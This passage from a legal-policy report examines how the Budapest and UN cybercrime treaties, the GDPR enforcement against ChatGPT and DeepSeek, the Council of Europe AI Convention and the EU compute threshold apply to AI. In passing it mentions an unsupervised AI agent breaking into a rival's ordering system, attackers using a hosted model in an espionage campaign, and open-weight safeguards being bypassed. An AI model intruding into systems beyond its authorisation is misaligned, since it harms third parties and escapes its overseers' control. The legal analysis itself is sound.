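The negotiators of the UN convention kept the wording of this offence almost unchanged in Article 11, although they finished in 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared. They probably had good reason, because security researchers write and share programs that criminals could also use. Without the word "primarily" and the requirement of intent, many of these researchers would risk prosecution.

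### Company liability without a human offender

Article 12 of the Budapest Convention makes a company liable for an offence committed for its benefit by someone in a leading position, or by someone working under its authority if poor supervision by its leaders made the offence possible. The penalties may be criminal, civil or administrative.

In both situations the offender has to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. If a clerk at the wholesaler had broken into the rival's ordering system because nobody was supervising the sales office, the wholesaler could be liable. When an unsupervised AI agent does the same thing, no human has committed an offence, so Article 12 does not apply. A company could in theory reduce its legal risk by giving a task to software instead of staff, although the rival might still sue it for damages under national law.

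Article 12 does not cover the model's developer either. An attacker who rents access to a model is the developer's customer. The attacker pays a fee but does not work under the developer's authority or break into computers for its benefit.

### What happened when researchers tested the UN treaty on real incidents

Marotta and Madnick, who work at MIT's business school, compared the UN convention with more than 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They sorted the incidents into types and gave each type up to three points on each of four measures: how common it was, how well the treaty's provisions covered it, how many countries it affected and how complex the problems were. They rated the treaty "highly effective" for types that scored 9 to 12 in total, "moderately effective" for those that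 scored 5 to 8, and "requiring significant improvement" for those that scored 4 or less.

| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Treaty coverage | Total out of 12 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake and synthetic media scams | 33% | Adequate | 10 | Highly effective |
| AI-generated impersonation and fraud | 18% | Adequate | 8 | Moderately effective |
| Malicious use of AI tools | 11% | Moderate | 8 | Moderately effective |
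| Phishing and theft of login details | 9% | Adequate | 6 | Moderately effective |
| Misuse of facial recognition | 9% | Moderate | 6 | Moderately effective |
| Harmful AI outputs | 9% | Limited | 5 | Requiring significant improvement |
| Child abuse material and sextortion | 6% | Strong | 10 | Highly effective |

The remaining 5% were a mixed group that the researchers did not rate.

The totals are a poor measure of how well the treaty works because they also count how common and complex each type of incident is. Deepfake scams score four points more than phishing for those reasons, although both have the same coverage. The scoring also contains errors. Harmful outputs total 5 but have the rating for 4 or less, apparently because the table gives them two points for low prevalence instead of the one point on the paper's own scale. The coverage column is more useful, although it depends on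 the researchers' judgment and some groups are tiny (six percent of about 70 incidents is only about four).

On that reading, the results broadly agree with the text of the articles. Coverage is best for child abuse material, where the offence is well defined, and adequate for scams, which make up about half the sample. Article 13 of the UN convention helps with scams because it expressly includes deceiving a person through a computer system. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice to talk someone into sending money, that wording fits more naturally than the Budapest Convention's fraud offence, which covers manipulating data or systems.

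Coverage is weakest for harmful outputs, such as chatbot responses that encouraged self-harm or gave false medical advice, because such harm can occur without anyone intending it. The rating for facial recognition looks generous for a similar reason. Its examples include wrongful arrests after a system misidentified someone, which are serious injustices, but it is hard to find an offence in the treaty that the police or the software company committed.

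The paper goes further and argues that AI has become an "autonomous actor" that undermines the idea of criminal intent. Its sample gives this only limited support. Most of the scams had a person behind them who wanted the money, and the difficulty was finding that person, which was already the usual problem with online fraud. The argument is much stronger for harmful outputs and for agents like the wholesaler's.

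### New offences and duties of care

Governments could close several of these gaps with fairly small changes. Parties could use a protocol, as they did for racist content, to extend Article 12's rule about poor supervision to automated agents. The wholesaler would then answer for its agent as it would for its clerk. Marotta and Madnick recommend annexes or official guidance on applying the UN convention to AI, along with shared standards for investigating what an AI system did. Guidance would be quicker to agree than a protocol, but it can only interpret a treaty's words, so it could not make an AI agent count as a natural person.

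A duty on developers would be more ambitious. Legislators could borrow the test from the EU's nudification ban and hold a developer responsible if its model foreseeably helped people break into computers and it had not taken reasonable precautions. This test is close to negligence, where a court asks what a careful company would have done, and the prosecutor or claimant does not have to prove that the developer wished to cause harm. Developers would therefore lose the protection they have under Article 6.

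Intrusion is harder to regulate than nudification because a model cannot reliably check a user's claim that a test is authorised. Almost nobody has a good reason to make a realistic nude of another person without consent, so a filter can block such requests with little effect on legitimate users. But people who defend computers routinely look for weaknesses in software, and only the permission of the system's owner separates this work from a crime. Developers could verify their customers' identities and ask for proof of permission before allowing the riskiest work. This would probably stop many ordinary criminals, but it would also burden honest researchers, and a state intelligence service can supply convincing paperwork.

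A publisher of open weights has no customers to verify. The European Union's regulation makes some allowance for this by requiring a supplier whose safeguards are bypassed to take only corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The preamble mentions open-source releases as an example. A supplier is also not responsible for misuse that requires significant technical modification. These limits are fair to the publisher, but the modified copies stay in circulation, and the law then has to deal with each person who uses one.

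Most prosecutions would also still come after the damage. Penalties can deter, as the fall in denial-of-service attacks among parties to the Budapest Convention suggests, and the convention lets police step in early in some cases, such as when someone possesses a criminal tool and intends to use it. But it does not require parties to outlaw attempted illegal access, although many countries do. Most of the roughly 30 organisations in the espionage campaign faced only such attempts, because the attackers failed to get in.

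Anthropic disrupted that campaign by closing the attackers' accounts over about ten days while it investigated. This was possible because the model ran on servers where Anthropic controlled access. If the attackers had downloaded an open model, there would have been no accounts to close, and the targets would have had to rely on their own defences. The National Cyber Security Centre thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The Council of Europe took a similar view of hacking in 2001. Its commentary on the Budapest Convention describes effective security measures as the best way to prevent unauthorised access, and the criminal law as additional protection.

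## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek: what data rules reach

If a company handles personal data unlawfully, a data-protection authority can order it to stop, fine it, or both, without having to prove that anyone meant to do harm. Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, used these powers against OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, in 2023 and 2024, and against DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the chatbot of the same name, in January 2025.

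The Garante acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which shares its core principles with Convention 108. The GDPR is far more detailed, and it lets authorities fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, whereas Convention 108 leaves penalties to each party. The Italian cases therefore test what these principles, when strongly enforced, can do to an AI developer.

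### How ChatGPT left Italy and came back

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected. The Garante opened an inquiry after press reports of the leak and soon extended it to how OpenAI had trained its models.

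On 30 March the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions, which the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine the company, sets out in full. The main ones required OpenAI to:

- publish a notice about its use of personal data in training, addressed also to people who had never used ChatGPT;
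- let people object to that use, and have false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users their age, and plan a proper age check;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance.

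OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions due by then, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. On correcting inaccurate personal data, OpenAI said only that it was still researching the problem and that people could write to it in the meantime. The conditions covered people in Italy, but OpenAI offered its new opt-out form across the EU, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

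### The fine and the court that annulled it

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, about 1.6% of the company's 2023 turnover, and ordered a six-month information campaign. It was the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for failings over the legal basis for training, notice and age checks. Another €320,000 was for reporting the leak to the Irish authority but not to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the 2023 information campaign, because OpenAI had placed newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer without first agreeing the content with the Garante.

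OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision.

The ruling depended on which country's authority was in charge. Under the GDPR, a company whose processing affects people in several EU countries answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had formally opened its case, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as that establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed. The Garante had not reached a final decision when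 the change took place, so it should have sent the case to Ireland. Other authorities had already sent their cases there.

The judge did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal. The written reasons do not support the claim in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a comment from the day after the ruling, that the court overturned the substance of the decision. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports.

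OpenAI currently owes nothing under the decision, and the Garante has removed the text from its website, "temporarily" according to its notice. The court case did not cover the 2023 orders.

A company can evidently change its regulator during a case by setting up in another country. OpenAI told the Garante that it was already preparing the Irish subsidiary before the leak, so the timing may not have been tactical. Convention 108 has no lead authority, so this weakness comes from how the EU divides work among regulators, not from data-protection principles.

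The ruling also leaves the Garante free to act against companies with no base in the EU. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for failings in its privacy notice, its protection of minors and other areas, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Among the other failings, the company was late to appoint an EU representative, which only companies without an establishment in the EU must do.

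### The order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies that run DeepSeek what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they kept it in China. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

On 30 January, the Garante found that DeepSeek's app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that people who had already registered could still use the website. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante's order of that day, therefore treats DeepSeek as a service offered to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. The Garante objected that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, that the company had no EU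 representative, and that it stored data in China without the required safeguards. It imposed an immediate, "definitive" ban on processing the data of people in Italy and opened an investigation. Disobeying the order can lead to criminal penalties as well as fines.

The order has no end date, and the Garante still publishes it without any notice of annulment. Its practical effect is less certain. CADE's *Italy blocks DeepSeek chatbot over privacy concerns* describes the chatbot as still partly accessible after the ban. The Garante can press app stores, as the European Commission did over nudification apps, but it cannot switch off a server in China. Ten days before the order, DeepSeek had also published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of R1. Someone who runs a downloaded copy at home sends no data to DeepSeek, so the order does not affect them.

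### What the Garante could regulate

The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data only on one of six legal bases, including consent. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for training. The Garante found only that the company could not prove it had chosen any basis before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Garante left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest permits a company to train on much of the public web.

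The Garante went further on the duty to inform people. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but the training data could include anyone in the country with information about them online. OpenAI's privacy policy was in English and did not explain the training to either group. The company pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents it had published since 2016, but the Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them.

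The rules on minors were simpler to apply. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required parental permission for users under 18, but the company checked neither. After the Garante intervened, OpenAI hired an outside firm, Yoti, to check ages from an identity document, a credit card or a selfie.

Accuracy was a much harder problem because a chatbot produces likely text, so it can make convincing false statements about real people. OpenAI replied that it warned users about mistakes and that no language model could be completely accurate. A task force of European authorities had concluded in May 2024 that such warnings were useful but did not excuse the company from its duty of accuracy. The Garante considered the problem ongoing, so it sent this question to Ireland too, and no part of the €15 million fine was for false statements about people.

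Faces and voices are also personal data, so data-protection authorities have some power over deepfakes. The Garante (2026) reports that it warned people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and the nudification app Clothoff to imitate others.

### When a trained model counts as personal data

The duties of accuracy and erasure depend on an organisation holding data about someone. OpenAI told the Garante that its model was not a database but strings of numbers. It also argued that information should count as "dematerialised" once the company had converted it into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model learns from. Hamburg's data-protection authority had similarly argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data.

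The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Under the opinion, a model counts as containing personal data if its developer designed it to give out information about people in its training data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting a person's data from the model itself and the likelihood of getting it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

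Suppose a nurse's home address appeared on several web pages in a model's training data. If the model completes the address when a user types her name, or a researcher can recover it with a known attack, the model contains her personal data. If serious testing with both methods recovers no personal data about her or anyone else, the developer can argue that the model is anonymous, but the developer needs records to prove it.

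If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the Board thinks an authority could order the developer to delete the training data or even the model, where that is proportionate. But if the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if it was trained unlawfully. The Board's opinions are not legally binding, although the Tribunale di Roma treated an earlier one as authoritative and based its ruling on it.

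### Why correction and erasure are hard

A clerk can change or delete a nurse's address in a hospital's staff database because it is stored in one row. Training a model on the same address slightly changes very many weights, each of which also reflects many other texts, so the developer has no single record to change or delete.

The surest method is to retrain the model without her data, which can cost as much as the original training. Cheaper techniques, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights to suppress a fact, but researchers have often recovered facts that a model had supposedly unlearned.

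OpenAI told the Garante what it does in place of direct correction and erasure. It tries to correct a false statement with further training and, if that fails, stops the person's information from appearing in answers. When someone asks for erasure, it filters the data out of answers and leaves it out of the training of future models. The Garante's 2023 conditions had made erasure the fallback where correction was impossible. That makes sense for a database, but erasing data from a trained model is at least as hard as correcting it.

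A filter can protect the nurse from most users, but it blocks the name for everyone who shares it. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. The filter also has to run alongside the model, so it offers no protection once people can download the weights.

### A dangerous model with no personal data

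In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described an experiment with a model they used to look for new drugs. The model, trained on a public database of molecules, was normally set to avoid toxic ones. When the researchers rewarded toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of these molecules, and turning a design into a weapon takes materials and skills that the model does not provide.

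Data-protection law would barely apply to such a model. Its training data describes molecules rather than people, so the developer needs no legal basis for using it and has nobody to notify. The duty of accuracy concerns information about people, and more accurate toxicity predictions would make this model more dangerous anyway. If the developer sold access to it, the Garante could check how it protected customers' names and saved questions, and whether it kept children out. But an adult with a well-protected account could still ask the model for a nerve agent without the developer breaking any of these rules.

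General-purpose AI models usually learn from personal data, which gives data-protection authorities some power over them. But that power bears little relation to how dangerous a model is. A developer could remove the names from a million chemistry papers, and a model trained on them would still learn the chemistry. A small model trained on wedding announcements could do little harm, yet it would raise most of the questions that the Garante put to OpenAI. ChatGPT returned to Italy with new notices and forms, but the Garante's conditions did not limit what it could do. Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute, as some of the EU's do, depend on the model rather than on whether its training data is personal.

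### What defenders of data-protection law can answer

The best argument for data-protection law is that it was already in force. The Garante restricted ChatGPT more than a year before the EU adopted its AI Act, and banned DeepSeek three days before the Act's first provisions began to apply. It could act in both cases because the principles of data-protection law are technology-neutral.

The emergency order also changed OpenAI's practices within a month, while the fine took until late 2024 and a court later overturned it. The Tribunale di Roma noted that a national authority can still take provisional measures in urgent cases when another country's authority is the lead authority. The GDPR limits these measures to three months, but a company may worry more about losing a market for that long than about a fine it can contest for years.

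Convention 108+, once in force, would add protections better suited to AI than those in the 1981 text. Article 9 gives people the right to have their views taken into account in any decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing. They can also ask for the reasoning behind the processing. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant could ask why and point out that the income figure was wrong. A state may by law allow decisions made without considering the person's views if it provides suitable safeguards.

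A bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder under the GDPR in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Courts in Convention 108+ parties outside the EU would not have to follow that ruling. The right to an explanation also has a technical limit, because developers often cannot trace why a large model gave a particular answer.

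Article 10 of Convention 108+ requires organisations to examine the likely impact on people's rights before they start processing data, and to design the processing to minimise the risk. An AI treaty could borrow this procedure. The Italian cases show why the timing matters. OpenAI's first draft of an impact assessment dates from February 2023, almost three months after it launched ChatGPT, and the Garante found Character.AI's assessment late as well, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

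However, drafters would have to change what the assessment covers. Under Article 10, it concerns the rights of the people whose data an organisation processes, but the toxic-molecule model was not trained on personal data. A duty to assess that model would have to cover harm to anyone, and drafters would have to decide which abilities developers must test for.

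## The Council of Europe AI Convention: private companies and national security

Between 2022 and 2024 the Council of Europe negotiated a treaty on AI, as it had done earlier for personal data and cybercrime. The AI Convention commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiators disagreed mainly over private companies and national security, and on both subjects the final text requires less of governments than Convention 108 on data protection does.

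### What the negotiators wanted

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the talks from documents and seven anonymous interviews, including interviews with a government negotiator, a European Commission official and a civil society representative. The Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission spoke for all 27 EU countries. The United States was an observer without a vote, but many other governments badly wanted its signature.

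The negotiating committee first met in April 2022. The European Commission deliberately slowed its work, because the EU was still drafting its AI Act and EU governments did not give the Commission a mandate until November. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024.

The Commission wanted an "opt-out" treaty, which would cover companies by default but let a state exempt them. The United States wanted an "opt-in" treaty, which would bind only public bodies and their contractors unless a state chose to include other companies. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's 2023 executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so American officials had no domestic policy on companies to write into a treaty. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the United States. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, thinks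 the United States might otherwise have walked out.

The Commission had little to lose by giving way, because the AI Act was going to bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained. Many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, also preferred a treaty with many members to a demanding one. Companies had little reason to fight over the treaty, since American firms expected no new rules from it and European firms faced the AI Act anyway. Far fewer company representatives came to the plenary meetings after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023.

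Civil society groups such as AlgorithmWatch objected that most of the risks to human rights came from companies, but governments kept all non-state observers out of the group that drafted the text. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, also regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

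The United States wanted the treaty to apply more broadly to national security than the EU side did. The Americans argued that a government with a poor human rights record, such as China's, could not join a broader treaty without accepting limits on its security services. Hoxtell attributes this argument to the civil society interviewee, so American officials may have put it differently. The Americans also argued that states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds if the treaty was to set a worldwide standard.

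EU governments would not give the Commission a mandate to include national security in the convention. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the same governments had just insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act. The United States eventually accepted an exemption.

### What Article 3 requires for companies

Article 3 of the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius settles both disputes. Each party must apply the whole treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles, remedies and risk-assessment duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may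 change its declaration at any time.

Commentators disagree about how to describe this arrangement. Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach won, while Javadi calls the result an opt-out. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that the text does not explicitly cover private use.

Article 3 requires each party to choose one of two duties regarding private companies, so the wording doesn't quite fit any of these descriptions. Under a real opt-in treaty, a state could ignore private companies and still comply, but under Article 3 it would be in breach, because every party "shall address" the risks companies create. Under a real opt-out treaty, Chapters II to VI would apply to companies until a state declared otherwise, but Article 3 sets no such default.

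The lighter duty requires very little, though. A party does not necessarily need new legislation and can use administrative or even voluntary measures, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. The drafters expected states that chose this route to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved, but the treaty sets no deadline for doing more.

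If a recruitment agency uses AI to reject job applicants, their protection under the treaty depends on how their country has chosen to cover private companies. In a country that applies Chapters II to VI to companies, a rejected applicant whose rights are significantly affected should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority. The country must also have measures for assessing and reducing the risks of such systems. In a country that has chosen "other appropriate measures", the government could encourage recruiters to sign a voluntary code and argue that this addresses the risks. If the agency were screening applicants for a ministry, the full treaty would apply in both countries.

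Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups had wanted impact assessments at the design stage, but governments feared that rules on research would hold back innovation. A frontier developer could therefore train a new model largely outside the treaty, even in a country that applies the full text to companies. Once the developer releases the model, the treaty's duties in principle also cover its earlier design and development. It is less clear whether they cover a model that a company uses heavily itself but never releases, because Article 3 does not define "made available".

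### The declarations so far

Three of the 21 signatories have declared how they will deal with companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. When Norway signed in September 2024, it announced that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures".

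When the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The treaty therefore adds little to what companies in the EU already have to do.

Ukraine's declaration shows how little a government has to disclose. Article 3 requires a state to specify "how it intends to implement this obligation", but Ukraine repeated the treaty's wording and named no law, agency or programme. It can still add detail when it ratifies. The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, can also wait until they ratify to make their choice.

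### How the older treaties reach private persons

All three treaties bind states, not companies, but they differ in how much choice they leave states over national law. Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, for example, requires each party to make illegal access a criminal offence, and a voluntary code would not satisfy it. Once created, the offence automatically applies to private persons.

Convention 108 covers companies by default, because its Article 3 applies to automatic data processing "in the public and private sectors". A shop that keeps customer records on a computer comes under the same principles as a tax office. The EU's data-protection law also covers both sectors, so the Italian authority could act against OpenAI and DeepSeek without first asking whether the law covered private companies.

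The drafters of the older treaties had an easier job in this respect because they could spread rules that some governments had already accepted at home. Several European countries had data-protection laws that covered companies when the Council opened Convention 108 for signature in 1981, and fraud was a crime almost everywhere long before the Cybercrime Convention of 2001. During the AI talks, the most influential government outside Europe had no comparable law for companies, and the EU was still arguing about its own.

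The AI Convention allows fewer reservations than the Budapest Convention. Its Article 34 permits only one, for federal states whose central government cannot legislate for its regions. But a government doesn't need a reservation to spare its companies, because Article 3 already lets it choose the lighter duty for them.

### National security in the three treaties

Article 3 of the AI Convention deals with security in two paragraphs. The first allows a party not to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that they will still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. Civil society negotiators had pressed for that condition. The second paragraph excludes national defence from the treaty.

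The defence exclusion was almost inevitable, because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside the organisation's work. The convention takes its wording on defence from that statute. Governments that want a treaty on military AI will have to negotiate it elsewhere.

The national security exemption depends on what a system is used for, whoever operates it. Suppose an intelligence agency hires a company to run software that picks out travellers for questioning. If the purpose is national security, the treaty need not apply to the agency or its contractor. If the police use the same software to find shoplifters, the treaty applies, because it covers ordinary law enforcement. According to the explanatory report, the treaty also covers "dual use" systems when someone intends to use them for purposes other than national security.

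Governments will usually be the first to judge which purpose is involved. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* calls the formula "particularly elastic" and notes that states have invoked national security even for tariffs on steel and aluminium. Courts can limit this to some extent. The European Court of Human Rights already hears complaints about secret surveillance in Council of Europe countries, but under the European Convention on Human Rights, so people there would have that protection without the AI treaty. The Court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan.

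Convention 108, by contrast, would cover the agency's records about the same traveller because they are personal data. The treaty's principles apply unless the state can justify departing from them. Under Article 9, any departure must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society to protect state security or another listed interest. The 1981 text also let a state exclude whole categories of files from the treaty, which was a much bigger gap. Convention 108+ closes that gap and requires independent and effective review of data processing for security and defence. The AI Convention, adopted six years later, has no such requirement for the activities it exempts.

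The Budapest Convention would matter to this traveller only if someone broke into a computer to get his data. The convention has no general security exemption, but it allows for lawful intelligence operations. Article 27 also lets a party refuse to help with another party's investigation if it thinks helping would harm its own security.

Governments kept considerable freedom for their security services under all three treaties. This weakened the Budapest Convention relatively little, because its main targets were private criminals. It does much more harm to a treaty meant to stop governments from abusing AI, since intelligence services can use AI for surveillance on a scale that would once have required thousands of staff.

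### Reports and a Conference of the Parties

Supervision of the AI Convention begins at the national level, where Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially. The body must have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A government can use an existing body, such as a data-protection authority. According to the explanatory report, it can also place the work inside a government department, as long as the overseers are separate enough from those they oversee.

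Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat, on what it has done to apply Article 3 to public authorities and private actors. The first report is due within two years of joining, and later ones "periodically". The Conference decides what the reports must contain, discusses problems, and can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty.

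The treaty sets no timetable for the Conference's meetings. The Secretary General must call one when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it, and can call others when necessary. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they have to try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method. The treaty provides for no inspectors, court or fines.

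The parties can still make the treaty's reporting requirement useful. They must adopt rules of procedure within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and Hoxtell expects the first states that ratify to greatly influence how much governments disclose. A demanding reporting form would expose a government that relied entirely on voluntary codes for companies, but it might also discourage other states from joining.

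The Budapest Convention has no penalties either, but a government that has waited months for evidence from another knows the other has let it down, and can complain or become less helpful in return. If Norway enforces the AI Convention against companies and Ukraine does not, Norway may never notice and has no obvious way to respond. The AI Convention therefore depends more on honest reporting, but Hoffman's team found no detectable benefit from transparency procedures in other treaties.

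### Signatures and ratifications

The AI Convention had not entered into force by late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database then listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gave the same totals in September. The signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe members and five non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other six non-member states that took part in the talks, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

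The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, because the EU signed for all 27, so the other ratifications will probably have to come from states such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the fifth had arrived on 5 December 2026, the treaty could have entered into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

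Some websites have wrongly reported that the treaty is already in force. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to say that the treaty would take effect on 1 November 2025, after the United Kingdom, France, Norway, Moldova and others had ratified it. None of these four countries has ratified it, and France has not signed it in its own name. ICT4Peace was also too optimistic when it predicted in 2024 that the low threshold would bring the treaty into force early the next year.

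A wait of more than two years is not unusual for a Council of Europe treaty. The Budapest Convention took about two years and seven months to enter into force after it opened for signature, and Convention 108 took more than four and a half years. The delay matters in practice because states that did not take part in the negotiations cannot join until the treaty is in force, and even then every existing party must agree to invite them.

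### Breadth first, depth later

Defenders of the compromise argue that governments can strengthen a treaty with many members later, while a strict treaty that few join may have little influence. The text gives this argument some support, because the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. A party that starts with voluntary measures for companies can also replace its declaration later with a promise to apply Chapters II to VI. Convention 108 did not originally require independent data-protection authorities, but a protocol added that requirement in 2001. Hoxtell thinks the AI Convention could eventually match the reach of the Budapest Convention if enough states ratify it and find it useful.

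Strengthening a treaty after it is adopted can be slow. That protocol came twenty years after Convention 108, and Convention 108+ still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force, eight years after it opened for signature. An amendment to the AI Convention would enter into force only after every party had accepted it, so a single government could block it. A protocol would avoid the veto but bind only the states that chose to join it. Governments are also free to change their declarations, so one under pressure from its technology companies could replace a strong declaration with a weak one.

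The concessions have also not yet brought in the United States, the country they were mainly meant for. Hoxtell considers the United States highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump, who has rescinded the executive order on which its negotiating position was partly based. The weaker rule on companies that the other governments agreed to will remain in the treaty even if the United States never joins.

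Smaller states may find the treaty more attractive, particularly if they have no AI law and want a model. The Council of Europe offers training and a voluntary method for assessing AI's impact on human rights, called HUDERIA. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea, among others, have shown interest in becoming observers. However, states can use HUDERIA without signing, and the treaty encourages its parties to help outsiders meet its standards, so governments have less reason to ratify. The older treaties give their parties quicker access to evidence and freer data flows, but the AI Convention reserves little for its parties except a seat at the Conference, which those from outside the Council of Europe will have to help pay for.

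Critics reply that the compromise left out the actors that matter most. Private companies lead AI development, and ICT4Peace warns that the "light oversight" of them may disappoint people who wanted a stricter treaty, although it accepts that negotiators may have had no better option. The treaty also largely excludes security services and armed forces.

This criticism is partly unfair to a human rights treaty. Public authorities use AI to decide who receives welfare benefits, whom the police investigate and who may cross a border. Errors in those decisions can deprive people of income or freedom, and the treaty covers such decisions in full unless national security is involved. A country with no rules on these AI systems would have to change a good deal to comply.

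On private companies, the critics have the stronger case. The treaty will probably be strictest in the EU, where it is needed least because the AI Act already regulates companies. It might have pushed governments without such a law to write one, but it lets them choose voluntary measures instead. Wide membership would make up for this only if governments that chose the lighter option later moved to the stronger one. None has had the chance yet, because the EU is the only party.

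Even if the convention fully covered companies, Chapters II to VI would not limit how capable a model may be or define which models are powerful enough to need special rules. These chapters address the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They call for testing before a system's first use "where appropriate" and require each party to consider whether to ban certain uses. Those rules on capability would still be missing in Norway, which has promised to apply all of these chapters to its companies.

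## The EU's computing threshold: writing rules for a fast-moving technology

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the AI Convention, has a rule on capability. The rule identifies the most capable general-purpose AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, and gives their developers extra duties. Legislators had to describe the technology with a number to write this rule, and that number has quickly become outdated.

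### How the presumption works

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has this figure.

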